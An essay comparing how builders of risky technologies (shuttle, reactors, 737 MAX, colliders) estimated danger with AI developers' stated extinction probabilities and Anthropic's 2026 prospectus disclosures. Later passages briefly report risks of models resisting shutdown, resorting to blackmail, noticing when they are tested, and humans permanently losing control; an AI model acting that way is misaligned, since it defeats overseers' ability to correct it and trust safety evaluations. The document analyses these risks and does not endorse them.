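NASA's managers had a base rate for booster failures but rejected it. Feynman notes that of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind used in the shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes a safety study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had disregarded its own data, "apparently per sponsor direction".

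Feynman also collected four estimates of the risk from the shuttle's main engines. Management said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. No shuttle was lost to a main engine in 135 flights. The chance of that record was 7% to 26% if the independent engineer was right, and 64% if NASA's engineers were. The independent engineer had the least to lose, but he may have been too pessimistic, although later improvements to the engines could also explain the record.

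NASA managers' confidence in the space shuttle grew partly from near-misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, which were not supposed to erode at all. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that such a crack means the design has failed, even if the bridge does not collapse.

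NASA stood to gain from a low figure. Jones writes that the shuttle was unpopular and that opponents often threatened the programme, so NASA promised it would fly often and pay for itself. Feynman thought managers might have exaggerated its safety to keep their funding, or might sincerely have believed their figure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarises, at first expected to find misconduct, but concluded that the managers had followed the rules and made mistakes, having gradually come to regard the damaged seals as normal. If she is right, asking whether they were honest would not have exposed the error.

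### Reactor cores

In 1957, Congress was considering a law to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts about an accident in which a reactor's cooling and containment both failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

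The commission later paid for the 1975 study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that introduced systematic probabilistic assessment of reactors. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history, reports that some officials wanted to use the method to prove that reactors were safe. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

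By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in which cores melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three cores melted at Fukushima, so five melted in all. The table compares the results of different ways of counting with Rasmussen's figure.

| What to count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
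|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Melted cores | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |
| Accidents in the early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Accidents of a kind the study had covered | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Rasmussen's estimate was also in melted cores, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not really three separate tests of it. The last row counts only Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the study had left out the main causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were poor control-room instruments at the first and unanticipated actions by operators at the second. They estimate that Rasmussen's team calculated the risks it knew about fairly well but missed about two-thirds of the total.

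People disagree about whether the early reactors should count. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that accidents costing over $20 million have become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s. This is a good reason to give early accidents less weight when estimating the risk from a reactor today. But Rasmussen's team made its forecast in 1975, and that forecast covered the years soon after. A lower accident rate also doesn't mean less damage, since Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents in the paper's database.

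In Rasmussen's defence, his team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. American reactors have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At his estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be 18%, so the American record doesn't refute his estimate. Even the worldwide record is only moderate evidence against it, since three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have a 4% chance at that rate.

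Some critics think such calculations are bound to come out too low. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculations can't allow for links between whatever starts an accident and the equipment meant to stop it. At Fukushima, for example, the earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami it caused then flooded the backup generators.

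An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found problems with the Rasmussen study before any of these accidents. *Reports Summary Wash 1400* quotes the reviewers as saying that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were convinced that it greatly understated the margins of error. They also complained about the "soothing tones" of the study's summary. About two months before Three Mile Island, the government withdrew its endorsement of the study, a decision covered in the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

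Rasmussen's estimate was still much better than the one from 1957. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radiation, which works out to about one such accident per 7,500 reactor-years. That is more than 100 times the one in a million that the 1957 experts estimated, though the comparison is rough because Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building they had in mind. Both estimates came from people with a stake in nuclear power, but Rasmussen's team had to calculate its figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which left less room for wishful thinking.

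### The Boeing 737 MAX

A builder can get the frequency of a failure about right and still be badly wrong about how much harm it will do. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake in normal flight, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so they classed the failure as one the FAA allows about once in 100,000 flight-hours.

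Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. By then the fleet had probably flown more than a million hours. Even if we add an earlier Lion Air flight whose crew recovered, MCAS may not have misfired more often than the rules allowed for the hazard class Boeing had assigned to the failure. The engineers were wrong about what the pilots would do. If Boeing had classed the failure as one that could destroy the aircraft, it would have had to show that the failure would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and the rules wouldn't have allowed a single faulty sensor to cause it.

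Boeing was losing customers to a new Airbus model. It had told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots did. Treating MCAS as a serious hazard would have made it harder to avoid requiring that training.

The FAA had less to gain and still misjudged the danger. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

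### Exxon and the tobacco companies

People at NASA and Boeing may have believed their own figures, but Exxon's public statements conflicted with its scientists' good estimates. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them were consistent with later temperatures. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, and the projections were about as accurate as those of academic and government scientists at the time.

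Exxon's executives spent many of those years stressing how uncertain the science was. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. Its scientists did publish some of their projections in journals, but most people heard from the executives and never read the journals.

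Tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that some of their own employees had recognized privately. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research and wrote that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American cigarette makers said in newspaper advertisements that they didn't believe their products were harmful. Smoking kills about half of the people who never quit. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't.

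In these cases, an outsider would have learned much more from an internal memo than from an advertisement. But we know about many of the memos only because people sued the companies or leaked the files. If a company's private and public estimates agreed, nobody would have had much reason to publish its files, so the cases we know about can't show how common this deception is.

### How much funding shifts a conclusion

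Drug trials are a fairer test because researchers can collect all the studies in a field, not only those that ended in scandal. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review drew on 75 papers that compared studies paid for by the makers of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding.

Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of industry-funded studies would. The data on side effects were too sparse to show whether funding made a difference.

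Industry studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. Part of the gap came from interpretation, since the conclusions of industry studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did.

Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The studies it compares also differ in ways other than funding. Companies may mainly run trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results even if everyone were impartial. Cochrane still concludes that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable findings.

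Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies reach favourable conclusions about 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable conclusion then multiplies the odds that a drug works by four, and an unfavourable one divides them by four. Now suppose industry studies reach favourable conclusions about 95% of the drugs that work and 39% of those that don't, or 67% of all drugs. A favourable conclusion then multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, but an unfavourable one divides them by about 12. People should therefore give a company's favourable conclusion about its own drug less weight than an independent one, and its unfavourable conclusion more.

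This effect in drug research is tiny compared with the thousandfold gap between NASA managers' and engineers' estimates of the probability of an accident. Drug researchers have to count patients according to a plan they wrote in advance, often with a regulator watching, while NASA's managers had no such constraints on their estimates.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Some builders gave extremely low probabilities for events that could happen only once. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such figures at face value, even from honest experts. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual risk is

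P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. About 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw, so the risk would hardly change even if a better calculation lowered the report's estimate to one in a trillion.

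A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on the arithmetic. Flaws can also lie in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity.

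In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, suggested that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe almost immediately thought this was wrong. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* quotes a later report in which Teller and Emil Konopinski concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely, however hot the air became. The physicists wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, but they had a strong reason to get the answer right, because they and their families would have died with everyone else if they were wrong.

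People often say that Arthur Compton, the physicist Tegmark named his constant after, accepted a risk of three in a million. The figure comes from his 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, but accounts of it differ. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes three in a million as the highest risk Compton would accept, not a risk anyone had calculated. The historian James Hershberg, interviewed in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, puts the figure at three in 10 million.

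When the physicist H.C. Dudley cited a three-in-a-million chance of ignition in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe called ignition "simply impossible". Citing Compton as a precedent for calculating and accepting a small chance of extinction is therefore risky, since the physicists may never have calculated one.

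Bethe was probably right about the physics, but Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that "impossible" can only mean impossible if the calculation has no mistakes. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

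The clearest example of a flawed safety argument comes from particle colliders. Before the Brookhaven collider started up in 2000, one influential paper put the chance that it would create dangerous strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than 2 in a billion. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom found that the argument had overlooked survivorship bias. When they corrected for it, the estimated risk fell to below one in a trillion per year.

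The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider did better by offering several arguments. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or black holes like them would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist. But these arguments share some physics, so they could fail together, and like a reactor's backup pumps, they give less protection if they can.

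*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, one of these physicists, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may imply a probability that low, but nobody can be that sure an argument is correct. The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, as its builders expected, but that outcome would also have been likely if the risk had been 1 in 1,000.

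The method's weak point is that someone has to guess the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Lowering that guess from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million in the example above cuts the final risk from one in a million to 2 in a billion. An error in a proof that dropping a pencil is safe wouldn't make pencils dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has described a way for a pencil to destroy the world, whereas physicists had described ways a collider might. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to use 1 in 1,000 or one in a million.

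The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and the true risk is only 1%, the overall risk is about 70%. With the same assumptions, an estimate of 10% falls only to 7.3%. Possible errors in the argument are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion or at 99%, but a weaker reason to move far from 10%.

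### Builders who overstated the danger

Famous disasters give a misleading picture of builders' accuracy. Suppose 1,000 builders each correctly say that their machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a terrible accident. We should expect about one accident. People will write about that builder's complacency and forget the other 999. To judge builders fairly, we also have to look for cases where they were right or too pessimistic.

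Jones reports that a NASA risk analysis put the Apollo programme's chance of success at less than 5%, and that another estimate was that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in 10 million.

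Apollo's high risk estimates may have proved wrong partly because they led engineers to take more care. Jones credits the programme's success to engineers who knew how dangerous the missions were and took extraordinary care. But NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. If organisations drop their alarming estimates and publish their reassuring ones, the record of builders' estimates may be missing some that were too high.

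In 1974 some of the biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under strict precautions. They gave no probability of disaster. The precautions slowed their own research, though regulating themselves may also have helped them avoid harsher laws.

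The US government adopted similar rules and relaxed them within a few years, as experiments suggested that the bacteria were much less dangerous than feared. Nobody has confirmed an outbreak caused by an organism made this way. The biologists probably overestimated the danger, but we can't be sure, because they had mainly said they didn't know how large it was, and the strictest precautions were in force when people knew least about it.

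Some builders were accurate. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of several rockets with the risk from known causes. For the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the early failure rate was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas it was about three times, and for the Delta the two were roughly equal. Delta's designers had started from an earlier rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that kept failing.

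Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the true risk of a new system is often around five times the calculated risk, and more if the technology is very new, the schedule is tight or managers put cost ahead of safety. Most of their data come from spaceflight, so the multiplier is only a rough guide elsewhere. It also applies to risks calculated from known failures. AI developers have no such calculations for extinction, so it would make no sense to multiply someone's 10% estimate by five.

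Nearly all of these builders said their technology was safe, whereas some AI developers say their own products might kill everyone. Apollo's analysts and the biologists at Asilomar were exceptions, and both seem to have overstated the danger. Two cases are too few to show that builders who give warnings usually exaggerate, and we can learn little about them from the many builders who gave reassurance.

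*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares people who warn about AI with the engineers who tried to stop Challenger's last launch, and points out that the probabilities they give are "very far from tiny". The comparison fits a safety researcher at an AI company fairly well. It fits a chief executive less well, because even though he may share the engineers' opinion of the danger, his job is to decide whether to go ahead, as the managers did with the launch.

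## What risk have AI developers stated, and to whom?

Several people who run or work for AI companies have estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, mostly between 10% and 25%. Others in the industry decline to give a number or dismiss the danger. These statements are hard to compare because they concern different outcomes and periods, and because one company can describe the risk differently to journalists, users and investors.

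### Who has given a figure

| Speaker | Role | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Date | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | October 2023 | Podcast |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 2025 | Interview with Axios |
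| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | Public post on X |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI | 10–20%, later about 20% | AI ends humanity | None given | March 2024 onwards | Technology conference, then interviews |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | None | Worst case is "lights out for all of us" | None given | January 2023 | Interview at an investors' event |
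| Lila Ibrahim | Chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" | Human extinction | None given | August 2026 | Magazine interview |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | None | Called doomsday talk irresponsible | None given | July 2017 | Live broadcast on Facebook |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | None | Called end-of-the-world stories about AI damaging | None given | January 2026 | Podcast |

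Lists of p(doom) figures usually leave out most of these columns. For this reason, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the figures directly. It also flags speakers who lead or co-founded companies that build AI systems.

Amodei's figures are vague, and neither is for extinction alone. His 2023 podcast figure combined the chances that an AI system goes wrong by itself, that people misuse one, and that AI sets off a conflict. His later remark to Axios, recalled in its article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, was about things going "really, really badly". If extinction accounts for less than 40% of Amodei's 25%, then Hubinger, despite giving a much smaller figure, thinks extinction is more likely than his chief executive does.

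In 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, so treating their figures as separate estimates would be double counting. Hinton's figure also partly reflects other people's opinions. He said the same year that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave 10% to 20% to allow for all the people he knew who thought it was lower.

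Altman doesn't seem to have put a number on the risk, but in September 2026, according to Axios, he said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters."

Basir (2026) reports in *Can AI cause human extinction?* that Ibrahim told Fortune that giving a probability would be "just guessing". "Not zero" could mean one in a billion or one in two. But she, Altman and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hardly anyone would sign such a statement about a one-in-a-billion risk, so her signature is a better indication than "not zero" of how large she thinks the risk is.

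Zuckerberg and Huang dismissed talk of doom without giving a number. Zuckerberg was replying to Musk's warnings, years before today's language models existed. Huang's company mainly sells chips to AI developers. He publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025, but Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* shows that they were arguing about limits on chip exports to China, so the rebuke isn't evidence of what Huang thinks about extinction.

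Two of the most frequently quoted scientists no longer work for the largest developers. Hinton left Google in 2023 and is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. His estimate of 10% to 20% is for human extinction within about thirty years. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and while there he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." He has since founded a company, AMI Labs. In April 2026 he wrote that any p(doom) is a wild guess, but that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 10% could agree with him and still put the chance of AI doom at 1%.

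### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he thought people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes. In his view, people at Anthropic had grasped them but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

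Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making sure it acts as people intend) and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not the company's, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

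A third researcher, Samuel Marks, agreed with Coxon. According to ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026), Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He thought developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they expect less careful rivals to build the technology if they don't.

Coxon also claimed that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. If he and Marks are right, the public figures may understate what senior people believe. Outsiders can't check private conversations, and a public figure of 25% is hardly soothing. But a reader who assumes that executives are exaggerating should know that two people who worked with them think the opposite. (Whether developers gain more from high figures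 or low ones is a separate question.)

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He then published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, by paddo's count 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving much the same warning for years. One difference was that current employees of the company confirmed it. Fortune (2026) adds that earlier critics who resigned had mostly left OpenAI, while Anthropic had presented itself as the company most concerned with safety.

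Some people thought the statement was a blunder, and others saw it as advertising for a company that was about to sell shares. The computer scientist Cal Newport took it as a threat and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Senator Bernie Sanders used it to promote his bill to ban superintelligence.

Axios suggested that most people heard a safety alarm. Researchers may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but the public doesn't. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and Boeing didn't know how to make it safe.

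The comparison is fairer to Hubinger than it may seem, because its warning is about the next aircraft rather than the current one, and he was also talking about AI that nobody has built yet. He was in effect telling people that his employer is trying to build something that he thinks might kill them, not that Claude, Anthropic's current chatbot, has a 10% chance of doing so.

Hubinger's appeal to uncertainty doesn't soften his statement much either, because he still gave a minimum and said who would die and by when. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks poorly of the debate about existential risk but credits Hubinger with at least being clear about what he meant.

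### What Anthropic tells different audiences

In the same months, Anthropic was describing AI risk to people who use its models and to investors.

| Audience | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Amodei) | The future of AI as a whole |
| Readers of X | Over 10% chance that AI kills all humans (Hubinger) | Every AI system in the next decade |
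| Readers of system cards | Misalignment risk "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September | One model at its release |
| Investors reading the prospectus | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Anything that might hurt the business |
| Investors meeting Amodei before the share sale | An "age of miracles" | The benefits |

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. "Misalignment risk" here is the risk that the model causes harm by pursuing aims that people didn't intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a longer assessment of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows some of what judging this risk involves. Anthropic's staff examined specific ways the model could do harm, what had happened during its training, and the abilities it would need to do harm,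 such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't follow.

Hubinger has said both that the risk from today's model is low and that the risk over the next decade is high. These statements are compatible. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year, the total after ten years is about 10%, and about half of that comes from the last year. A company could honestly call the first year's risk low, and an employee who expects a 10% chance of extinction over the decade could honestly agree.

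We would expect a move from "very low" to "low" near the start of such a path, but it is weak evidence for one, because the ratings are words and nobody outside Anthropic can tell even roughly what probabilities they stand for. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000,000 and "low" means 1 in 100,000, the risk is still tiny. If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a company that releases several models a year is taking a serious risk.

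Investors can sue a company that left an important risk out of its prospectus if the risk then materialises and the shares lose value, so the company's lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong. Interviews and system cards have different purposes. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October.

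Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's include losing key staff, an interruption in the supply of chips from Taiwan, and models that resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. The company also warned that it may be unable to insure itself adequately, because the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

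Anthropic describes these as risks to its business. It warned investors that a serious accident with another company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring strict regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders would want to know about that, but extinction is an odd thing to warn them about because they can't protect their money from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

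That may be one reason not to put a number on the risk. The passages that CBS News, Boston 25 News and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quote contain no probability of extinction. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to propose listing the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) describes, and again on 10 November to set a price of $70 to $78 a share. Reports of the amendments concern money and the listing, not the wording of the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, covers the investor meetings that began on 10 November. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reports that Amodei pitched an "age of miracles" during those weeks. This is compatible with his 25% estimate of things going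 very badly, which leaves a 75% chance that they don't.

### Where the accounts really differ

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the prospectus. In his reading, the company wants to claim a great mission but also to sound as much like a normal business as possible. It mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones.

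The wording that IBTimes UK quotes supports him. The filing attributes worries about such risks to people "both within our organization" and outside it, including regulators and other researchers. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the company's leaders share the concerns, whereas Hubinger had written that "we" believe it.

Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for Reuters in September, note that few if any companies have ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Anthropic was unusually frank for a company selling shares, but less frank than its own staff.

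An investor who read only the quoted passages wouldn't learn that the chief executive had put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%.

The two accounts of safeguards also differ. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company wrote in the prospectus that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Having no plan is a much bigger problem than being unable to offer a guarantee, since even carmakers can't guarantee that their brakes will never fail.

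Anthropic also told investors in the draft prospectus that models may notice when somebody is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is a reason to put less weight on the system cards. Someone who read only a rating of "low" could miss how uncertain it is.

Amodei has publicly called for slower progress, while Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI because the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. Amodei can hold both positions if he thinks Anthropic would achieve little by slowing down alone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic commits to only one of Amodei's proposals on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and wants the rest to apply to the whole industry. Still, Amodei's essay and the prospectus could give readers opposite ideas of how fast Anthropic intends to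 go.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's leaders have often warned the public about AI risk but have given few numbers. In 2023 the company wrote that it would operate as if the risks were existential. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", which seems at odds with Coxon's claim that people there hadn't grasped the stakes. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He gave his 22% estimate for an AI takeover in 2023, when he didn't work there, but he hasn't become much more optimistic. Axios quotes him as expecting that if superintelligence were built without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die" as a result.

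Investors have no comparable document from OpenAI. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to sell shares, but Altman then signalled that the sale wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

SpaceX sold shares to the public that month. Wang and Soni count about 38 pages of risks in the 277-page main body of its prospectus. SpaceX warned investors, for example, that the "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot Grok might produce abusive or misleading answers. Musk's 20% estimate of AI risk isn't far below Amodei's 25%. Yet SpaceX's risk section is less than half as long as Anthropic's, even though it also covers the risks of its rocket business. The length of a risk section is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a company's leader thinks AI is.

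## Do developers' interests push their estimates up or down?

When someone at Anthropic says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, he is talking about a more advanced version of what his employer sells. Some listeners take the estimate as advertising. Others suspect that the real risk is higher, since companies usually play down the dangers of their products. Developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate the risk, and which matter more may depend on the audience.

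### How talk of danger could pay

A warning that AI could wipe out humanity can also advertise it, because a system that capable could surely do commercial work such as customer service. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Warnings might also lead to rules that hurt a developer's rivals more than the developer itself. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose half of it. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that some sceptics expect talk of doomsday to produce rules that favour the giants. It quotes Yann LeCun, who thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate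 all the information people receive. (LeCun has interests of his own, as the founder of an AI company and a former employee of Meta, which gave away models that strict rules might have restricted.)

Some sceptics also say that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. This could suit a developer, because people can sue now over harm from a chatbot's bad advice but not over an extinction that hasn't happened. But alarm about extinction can also draw more attention to AI overall. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that policymakers hurried to propose new restrictions on AI after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

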